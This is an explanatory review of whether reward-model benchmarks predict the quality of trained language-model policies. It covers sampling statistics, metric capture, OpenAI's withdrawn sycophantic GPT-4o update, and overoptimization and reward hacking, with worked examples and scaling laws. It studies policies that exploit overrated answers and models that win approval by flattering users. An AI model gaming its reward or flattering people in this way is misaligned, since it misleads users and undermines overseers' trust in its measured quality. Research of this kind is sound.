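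Small samples make it especially hard to show that one benchmark predicts better than another. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for reward models that judge replies in cognitive behavioural therapy. Zhou and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 16 replies, then ranked the models by how closely their choices resembled a reference counsellor's reply. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with PRMB scores and 0.63 with RewardBench 2 scores, and they conclude that PRMB is the more reliable predictor. The published p-values imply that they tested only nine reward models, which gives approximate confidence intervals of 0.07 to 0.93 for PRMB and −0.05 to 0.91 for RewardBench 2. Swapping two neighbouring models in one of the rankings could produce a difference this small.

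### Why good reward models are hard to rank

A correlation also depends on how varied the reward models are. Height predicts basketball ability fairly well among adults in general but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this restricted range. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, then shrinking the spread of benchmark scores to a fraction u of its original size changes the correlation from r to

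r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 when the spread among reward models halves, and to 0.40 when it shrinks to a quarter. The benchmark is as accurate as before, but the scatter is larger relative to the differences between reward models.

The PPO results from Malik and colleagues contain an extreme case. Twelve of their 17 reward models shared the policy's lineage and had learned from Tulu preference data, three of them from deliberately reversed preferences. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result depends heavily on which of the twelve are counted:

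| Reward models counted | Number | RewardBench 2 | PPO result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 12 | 6.1–68.5 | 38.0–60.7 | 0.88 |
| Without the worst | 11 | 22.1–68.5 | 54.2–60.7 | 0.88 |
| Only the nine good ones | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | −0.26 |
| The nine without the lowest scorer | 8 | 55.5–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | −0.22 |

The negative correlations are too uncertain to show that a better benchmark score leads to a slightly worse policy. With nine reward models, the interval around the correlation of −0.26 runs from −0.79 to 0.49. The PPO results also span only 1.2 points, and two runs with matching reward models differed by 0.8, so most of the variation may be due to chance, which no benchmark could predict.

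The same nine reward models differed more at best-of-16 sampling, where their results spanned 5.8 points, and RewardBench 2 predicted those results somewhat better. The correlation was 0.71, although it falls to 0.35 without the lowest scorer.

For a developer who, like Malik and colleagues, has several decent reward models of the right lineage, the benchmark gives almost no help in choosing between them, but a bad choice lowers the trained policy's score by only about a point. Other developers can't assume the loss will be this small. Frick and colleagues also started with good reward models, and their policies ended up 44 Arena points apart, far more than the voting error. Restricted range also makes their negative correlation for RewardBench hard to interpret, since they tested only high-scoring reward models.

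### How noise weakens a correlation

The weak correlations under PPO do not by themselves show that benchmark scores are useless, because random error in either the scores or the measurements of policy behaviour makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is.

Schultzberg gives an invented example of a team that improves a customer support chatbot and records how much each change affects an offline test and how much it affects customers. The true effects on the test have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 or 80% of the observed variation is real. The true effects on customers have a variance of 0.09, and error adds another 0.09, so only 50% of that variation is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the team will observe

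0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The correlation has shrunk from 0.77 to 0.49. Collecting more changes wouldn't help, because the estimated squared correlation would only converge on 0.24. The team would have to measure each change more precisely or correct for the known amount of error.

This matters more in some of the reward model experiments than in others. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and their published intervals imply a voting error of about 5. Roughly 93% of the variation is therefore real, and correcting for the rest raises the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.80. This correction leaves out random variation between training runs, which can't be estimated because each policy was trained once. On Malik and colleagues' plateau, the two matching runs suggest a random error with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 points,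 more than the standard deviation of 0.4 observed across all nine policies. One pair of runs gives a very rough estimate, but it is enough to show that random error could hide almost any relationship in these nine results.

Measurement noise does not explain every weak correlation. Schultzberg's R² of 0.023 for the Upworthy headlines was already corrected for noise. The measurements were also fairly precise, since 93% of the variation in headline ratings and 74% of the variation in clicks was real rather than noise.

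The correction is also imprecise in small samples. Schultzberg simulated 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, and the corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17. No experiment that trained policies used close to 200 reward models.

Measurement error can also make a surrogate look too good. If the errors in the two measurements have a correlation of 0.3, Schultzberg's correction gives an average R² of 0.86 when the true value is 0.60. Errors can be correlated in this way when both measurements use the same data. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench and also optimized their policies on RewardBench prompts, so an unusual batch of prompts could have affected both measurements. RewardBench 2 avoids this problem by using separate prompts.

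The usual correction for noise can also fail when candidates were selected beforehand. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the team has only run customer experiments on changes that scored above average on the offline test. The correction then subtracts more noise than the narrowed data contain and returns an R² of 1, when the true value is 0.6. Frick and colleagues didn't apply this correction, but they selected reward models by RewardBench score, so applying it to their RewardBench results would raise the same problem.

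### What happens when developers aim for the benchmark

All these calculations assume that the next reward model will resemble the ones already tested. Developers can break that assumption by training for the benchmark. The original RewardBench had been public for about a year when Malik and colleagues compared it with RewardBench 2. Scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97 across the 17 reward models that the team had trained and used for PPO, but agreed less closely for reward models from outside developers. Malik and colleagues suspect "metric capture", meaning that some developers had learned to raise their RewardBench scores in ways that did not carry over.

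Restricted range could explain part of this difference. The 17 reward models include the three deliberately poor ones, which score badly on everything. Without them, the correlation between the two benchmarks drops from 0.97 to 0.90. Outside developers don't usually publish deliberately poor reward models, so the correlation among theirs would probably be weaker even if nobody had tried to score well on the benchmark.

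A cleaner test changes only the training data. Malik and colleagues say the Skywork preference data was selected from existing datasets to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. Three of their reward models had the same base model, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but two were trained on Tulu data and one on Skywork data.

| | Tulu data (two runs) | Skywork data |
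|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 and 78.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 and 58.9 | 65.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 63.5 and 63.4 | 61.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.8 and 58.8 | 59.5 |
| Best-of-16 average | 53.6 and 53.0 | 49.2 |
| Average after PPO | 59.5 and 60.3 | 58.5 |

The Skywork data raised the RewardBench score by more than 8 points and the RewardBench 2 score by about 6, but it lowered agreement with human votes, the best-of-16 average and the PPO result. A developer choosing between the two datasets by RewardBench score would have picked the one that led to worse policies on these tests.

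The Skywork data may still have taught the reward model something useful. Among Malik and colleagues' best Tulu-based reward models, switching from Tulu to Skywork data raised accuracy on the Focus domain from 71.3% to 93.7% and on safety from 81.1% to 88.0%, while accuracy on factuality fell from 74.3% to 62.9%. None of the seven best-of-16 tests measures safety, and of all the domains, factuality best predicted their results. A developer who cared most about refusing harmful requests might prefer the Skywork data.

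A correlation measured before a benchmark becomes a target may not last, whatever the developers' intentions. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their test items could leak into training data and suggest periodically replacing the human votes with new ones. Fresh items would prevent a reward model from scoring higher by memorizing the old ones, but developers could still concentrate on whatever the benchmark measures.

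### Do the experiments measure the true endpoint?

The reward model experiments check benchmark scores against outcomes that are themselves stand-ins for what users need from a policy.

The gold reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment are the most artificial. They have a common origin with the reward models under test, so they might share a bias toward long answers. A policy that wrote longer answers would then score higher under the gold model too, and this would register as an improvement.

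Malik and colleagues averaged scores over automatic tests, which has the advantage that many of the answers are plainly right or wrong. But the measured quality of a policy depends partly on which tests are included and how much each counts. In the best-of-16 experiment, performance on instruction following and on questions about obscure facts was less closely related to performance on the other tests.

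Good answers to test questions may also fail to help people. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomized trial in which people used language models to identify a medical condition. The models alone, given complete descriptions written by doctors, identified the condition in 95% of cases. People using the models did so in 34%, no better than people without them. In the reanalysis, accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the descriptions and to 64% when the information emerged over a conversation. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30-point drop to factors outside the conversation, such as whether people followed the model's advice.

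If a loss of this kind affected every policy equally, it would not matter for choosing a reward model, since the best policy would still be best. The trial doesn't show whether the losses are equal, but it makes that seem unlikely, because a policy that asks good questions and explains itself clearly should lose less than one that answers well only when it has all the facts.

PRMB's outcome measure is further from the true endpoint. Zhou and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, to measure how similar a chosen reply was to the reference counsellor's. They call it "a surface-level metric" that doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. The benchmark's correct answers are also counsellors' replies from the source cases, so a reward model that simply prefers the way counsellors phrase things would score well on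 both the benchmark and the outcome measure. Three licensed therapists agreed with the benchmark's labels for 86% to 94% of 200 sampled pairs, which supports the labels but does not show that clients would get better.

The votes that Frick and colleagues collected on Chatbot Arena come closest to measuring what people want, because visitors judged answers to their own questions. But people may still vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. Frick and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores with style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates how much each contributes to winning, separately from the policy's score.

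| Policy trained with | Arena score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1185 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 | 1177 |

Adjusting for length and formatting reduced the best policy's lead over the starting policy from 38 points to 32, so they accounted for about a sixth of it. The order of these policies did not change. The benchmark's accuracy on human votes predicted the adjusted scores slightly less well than the original ones, while its correctness scores predicted both equally well. A small part of the agreement between PPE's human votes and the Arena results therefore probably came from voters in both preferring the same style.

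Style control removes only the features that someone measured, so it would not detect a policy that won votes by flattering people or sounding overly certain. Approval can also be a poor guide to usefulness in expert work. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which health workers had a higher opinion of patient notes written with a language model's help but did not get better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them.

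### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before release. In A/B tests, which give the new version to some users and the old one to others, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update. The programmer Simon Willison thought that the biggest mistake was to trust the measurements over the testers' impressions, which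 he calls "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI had also added a reward signal to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This is OpenAI's explanation of its own error, and it doesn't separate the effects of the changes.

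An A/B test is a randomized trial on real users, so by the usual standards of evidence it should have been the most reliable check. It failed because user approval was the wrong endpoint. People who enjoy being agreed with will rate an agreeable model highly, and the harm, such as being encouraged to make a bad decision, may come later or never show up in the ratings. Chatbot Arena has the same weakness. Frick and colleagues collected votes over six days, and the median voter cast only one, so a reward model whose policy learned to flatter people could have done well in that experiment.

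## Why can training against an accurate reward model make a policy worse?

Benchmark accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, but training against the reward model makes the policy produce high-scoring answers more often. Some of those answers score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. An overrated answer that is too rare to affect the benchmark can become the policy's usual answer. Beyond some point, more training raises the scores the reward model gives while the true quality of the answers falls, which is called overoptimization.

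### An example with three answers

The economist Joshua Gans gives a small example in an appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A policy has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. C has far more of this feature than the others.

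To find the reward model's accuracy, draw two answers from the policy and ignore the pairs in which they are the same:

- A and B: 2 × 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.4802, ranked correctly
- A and C: 2 × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0196, ranked wrongly
- B and C: 2 × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0196, ranked wrongly

The accuracy is 0.4802 / 0.5194, or 92%.

Under best-of-N sampling, the reward model picks C whenever C is among the N answers. The chance that C is absent is 0.98^N. The reward model picks B only if all N answers are B, which has a chance of 0.49^N, and it picks A in the remaining cases. So

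expected quality = 0.4 × (1 − 0.98^N) + 0.9 × (0.98^N − 0.49^N) + 0.6 × 0.49^N

For N = 4, the chances of C, A and B are 0.078, 0.865 and 0.058, and the expected quality is 0.031 + 0.778 + 0.035 = 0.84.

| N | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average reward score | Expected quality | Accuracy on the selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 | 92% |
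| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 | 41% |
| 16 | 72% | under 0.1% | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 | under 0.1% |
| 64 | 27% | under 0.1% | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 | under 0.1% |

The reward score rises throughout, but quality peaks at N = 4 and from N = 19 is worse than with no selection. The last column shows accuracy recalculated on pairs of answers selected by best-of-N. B has almost disappeared by N = 16, so nearly every remaining pair consists of A and C, which the reward model ranks wrongly.

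A much less accurate reward model can do better here. Suppose a model always ranks C last but orders A and B correctly on only half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 54%, and its expected quality is about 0.75 at both N = 4 and N = 64. It does worse than the 92% accurate model at N = 4 but much better at N = 64, so the better choice depends on how hard the developer intends to optimize.

Training with a KL penalty follows the same pattern. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Expected quality is 0.86 at β = 0.05 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. As β approaches zero, expected quality falls to 0.4 because the policy converges on giving only C.

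### The first systematic measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to carefully measure this effect in language models. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

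The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas described the gain R in gold score:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In these formulas, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β (unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient) sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-N would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, or choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain would be 1.25 at the peak and would fall back to zero at d = 5.

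Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted new results up to N = 60,000 well. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result about the penalty may depend on their settings.

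One of their findings supports the use of benchmarks. They found weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of model size and amount of training data. But all the reward models came from one family and were trained on labels from one gold model, so the models' errors probably had much in common.

### Newer scaling laws

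DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows a similar decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula above also fitted DPO-style training. A quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fitted about as well.

Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality,

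gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use all the information in the data. Once K is large enough that the amount of data sets the limit, drifting further can't raise it. The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase of about 2.3. Adding data also raises the limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

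Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain reached. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted equally well, so the exact form of the rule is not settled. They only reweighted answers sampled from a fixed policy and did not test the rule by training a policy.

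The theory explains a plateau in quality better than a decline. The proof that the limit is reachable uses a reward model whose score equals an answer's expected true quality given the data. Optimizing against such a reward model can't lower average quality, so a decline requires scores that are systematically too high for some answers.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also found such a decline with a more accurate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, they trained language models to judge which of two stories is better and used these judges for online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the resulting policies on a scale like that of chess ratings.

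Training a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict raised its agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. The policy trained with this improved judge rose to a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the original judge was at 542. Higher accuracy didn't always lead to a worse policy. Among judges that give a verdict without reasoning, the trained one produced the better policy throughout, with a peak rating of 961 compared with 476 for the other policy.

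Reasoning judges were more accurate than non-reasoning judges at every size, but policies trained with the non-reasoning judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold judge, which also gives verdicts without reasoning, may favour policies trained with judges like itself. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

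### When the errors are random noise

The simplest assumption about a reward model's errors is that they are independent noise. Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would then reveal. Let the reward score be true quality plus noise, both normally distributed, with variances σ_r² for quality and σ² for noise. If optimization raises the average score by some amount, the share of the increase that is real is

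s = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

Wen and colleagues express accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically. A standard result for correlated normal variables gives the same relationship exactly:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

| Accuracy | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

A developer needs more than a benchmark accuracy score to tell whether further optimization will do harm. The formula calculates the real share of any gain from accuracy alone, and because that share is never negative, it implies that more optimization never does harm. For 92% accuracy the formula puts the share at 94%, but in the three-answer example quality ends up below where it started. This happens because the reward model's errors are concentrated on one answer, which also has the highest score.

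Gao and colleagues had already noted that independent normal noise can't produce the decline they measured. They attribute most of it to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers that are far too long.

Wen and colleagues compared the formula with their own best-of-N results and found outliers. When the gold reward model was the one trained without reversed labels, quality hardly fell, however hard they optimized against the substitutes. Quality fell noticeably with almost every substitute when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels reversed, even though some of these substitutes were about as accurate as substitutes in the first case.

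### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves a general version of this problem. A reward model with a sufficiently low average error on its data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error level above zero, there are data distributions on which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret.

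A variation on the three-answer example shows how a small average error can allow a large regret. Suppose the reward model correctly scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, but scores C at 0.95 when its quality is 0.4. The error on C is 0.55, but C makes up only 2% of the data, so the average error is 0.011. With enough optimization, the policy always gives C, and the regret is 0.5. If C made up one answer in a million, the average error would be 20,000 times smaller and the regret would be the same.

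If C's probability stays at 2%, the smallest average error that could raise C's score to A's is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which comes from overrating C by 0.5. Any reward model with a lower average error must rank A first, so optimizing against it is safe. But if the bad answer has a probability of one in a billion, the average error must be below half a billionth, and no benchmark with a few thousand items could confirm that.

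Fluri and colleagues also showed that a KL penalty doesn't always remove the problem, because a reward model can overrate a rare answer by enough to outweigh the penalty.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A reward model with this property would be safe however hard a developer optimized against it. Unhackability is almost impossible when the policy can give any mixture of answers, because the proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant. Weaker guarantees become possible when the set of policies is finite.

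A guarantee also returns if the policy stays close enough to where it started. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between reward score and true quality under the starting policy. Measure both in standard deviations from their starting averages, and let S be the new policy's average score. Then

improvement in true quality ≥ ρS − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − S²)

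Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of drift that grows very quickly when a rare answer becomes common. In Gans's original example, ρ is 0.88. At N = 4, χ² is 0.8 and the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.10 in quality. At N = 64, χ² is 25 and the formula allows a loss of 0.21. Both figures equal the actual changes because the bound happens to be exact with only three answers. With a real language model, the bound would usually be far more pessimistic than the actual change. It also doesn't cover answers that the starting policy never gives, since the correlation contains no information about them.

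Another approach is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training data reflect what the policy now produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a small policy and a gold reward model. Overoptimization decreased, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. The gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

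### When an imperfect reward model does no harm

Not every imperfect reward model eventually damages the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example, a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All of its scores are wrong, but best-of-N depends only on their order, so choosing from more answers can't systematically lower quality. The same is true of any distortion that preserves the ranking, though under PPO the gaps between scores matter too.

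Even some ranking errors are harmless. If Gans's reward model gave C a score of 0.50 instead of 0.64, it would still wrongly place C above B. Its accuracy would rise only from 92% to 96%, but expected quality at N = 64 would rise from 0.54 to 0.90, because A would have the highest score. Under heavy optimization, quality depends on which answers score highest, and plain accuracy gives those few answers no extra weight.

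*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as N increases: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states a theorem that quality changes direction at most once, for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too general. Suppose the three-answer example also had a fourth answer, with a quality of 1.0, the highest reward score and a probability of 0.0001, taken from C's share. Expected quality would then rise from 0.74 to 0.84 at N = 4, fall to 0.42 at N = 256, and rise to almost 1.0 at N = 100,000. A developer who sees quality falling therefore can't be sure that it would keep falling, although few would pay for 100,000 answers per prompt to check.

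### Drugs don't search for ways to move a marker

The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because a policy in training changes in response to its scores. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol and aldosterone because of its chemical structure, which stayed the same whatever the patients' blood tests showed. In the runs by Raychev and colleagues, the policy wrote 384 stories at each of about 460 steps, or roughly 177,000 in total. Each update made the policy more likely to write the kinds of story that the judge had preferred. If the judge preferred some kind of bad story, and such stories appeared often enough to be compared with others, training would tend to make them more common.

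This search requires no intent from the policy. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Developers now train far more capable policies.

Because training searches for outputs that the reward model overrates, a benchmark's past success is also weaker evidence than a medical marker's. If a blood test has predicted the effects of ten similar drugs, that is some evidence about the eleventh, because a drug's side effects don't depend on the test's flaws. But the flaws of a reward model affect the faults of the policy trained on it. A new reward model may have a new flaw, and training will tend to find it even if the benchmark predicted well for the previous ten.

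Drug companies search too. They screen thousands of compounds, keep those with the strongest effect on a marker, and have chemists modify the best ones and test them again. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-N to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. A company that picks the compound with the largest measured effect on a marker can overestimate that effect for the same reason. The selection can also be substantial, since choosing the best of 10,000 compounds corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 8.2, compared with 6.2 for the best-of-1,280 sampling that Wen and colleagues used.

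The reply is convincing for best-of-N, which resembles a single round of screening. It is less convincing for PPO and online DPO, which repeat the cycle hundreds of times in one run, with each round starting from the results of the last. Chemists also repeat rounds, but slowly, and they reject compounds for toxicity and other reasons unrelated to the marker. In a basic PPO run, only the reward score and the KL penalty determine which answers the policy learns to give.

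## Why do equally accurate reward models train policies of different quality?

Overoptimization requires a reward model that overrates some answers, but even two reward models that rank every answer correctly can produce different policies after the same amount of training. This happens because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training with algorithms such as PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between them, mainly for answers that the policy often writes.

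### How the spread of scores affects learning

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. They make an answer more probable if it scores above the policy's current average and less probable if it scores below. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible answer, and raising the logit raises the answer's probability. Leaving out the KL penalty, each update changes the logit of answer y by

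step size × π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score.

Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, and A is the best and C the worst. Two reward models both rank them correctly:

| Reward model | A | B | C | Reward variance | First change in A's logit (step size 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 | 0.133 |
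| Narrow | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.00027 | 0.0067 |

The policy gives A more than half the time after four updates with the wide reward model, but only after about 70 updates with the narrow one. A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. At β = 0.05, the policy ends up giving A over 99.9% of the time with the wide reward model but only 47% with the narrow one.

Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that a particular policy gives to a prompt:

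reward variance = Σ π(y) × (r(y) − V)²

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows training. The three-answer example shows why. With very small steps, the average score rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which here is Σ π(y)² × (r(y) − V)². A squared probability can't exceed the probability itself, so this sum can't exceed the reward variance. When the variance is close to zero, the training objective is almost flat, meaning that small changes to the policy hardly affect its average score.

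In a real language model, all the answers share the same weights, so the proof must also rule out a slope that starts out shallow and then steepens quickly. Razin and colleagues do this by showing that the curvature is small too. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score, because a policy that barely changes can't improve much by any measure.

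Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which may be one reason accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results in two of the earlier experiments.

Multiplying the narrow scores by 20 would solve the problem in the three-answer example, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling up the scores didn't change their results. They suggest that when variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise, which scaling amplifies too.

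They also rescaled each reward model's scores before comparing the models, so that the scores had a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. On that scale, reward variance is roughly the share of the variation in scores that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts and doesn't help the policy, because training changes only its answers. For example, a reward model that scores every answer to an easy question highly and every answer to a hard question poorly has widely spread scores but almost no reward variance.

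### Perfect accuracy and slow training

Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model in their proof scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks the others in reverse order. With 100 possible answers, it orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 2%. The proof covers only policies with a separate logit for each answer, so they also ran experiments with language models.

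Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs consisted of the policy's own answers. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's own scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt.

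| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

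The policy was trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that needs less compute than PPO and compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, a learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM, the model used to score the results. With longer training, the learned reward models' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

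After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only six reward models, Fisher's formula gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation with variance. In four variations, with a smaller policy and changes to its earlier training, the gold model or the scaling, that correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance predicted the rise in the training reward much more reliably than the rise in the gold score.

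Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlations for accuracy arise partly because they included a reward model built to be accurate but to train policies slowly. Among the five learned reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so the experiment can't show which of the two made training faster. The UltraFeedback results in the last column of the table are more troubling for benchmarks, which also use answers from other models. Of the five, the reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained poor policies.

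### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They used versions of each reward model with different amounts of training, so accuracies ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three criteria and every size of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

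Chen and colleagues' results are weak evidence that moderately accurate reward models train the best policies. The reward models that judged the policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, each less than a percentage point above the most accurate reward model in the corresponding test. Chance could also produce much of the pattern. If 20 reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would train the best policy only 5% of the time, and the best policy would usually come from a reward model of middling accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they didn't test this.

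The paper also compares how much the rewards varied during training. The best reward model for relevance gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one, while the best for completeness gave lower but more variable rewards. For factuality, the paper describes the rewards as less variable in one passage and more variable in another. Reward variance could explain the first two cases, but variation over a training run is not the same as the spread of scores for a single prompt.

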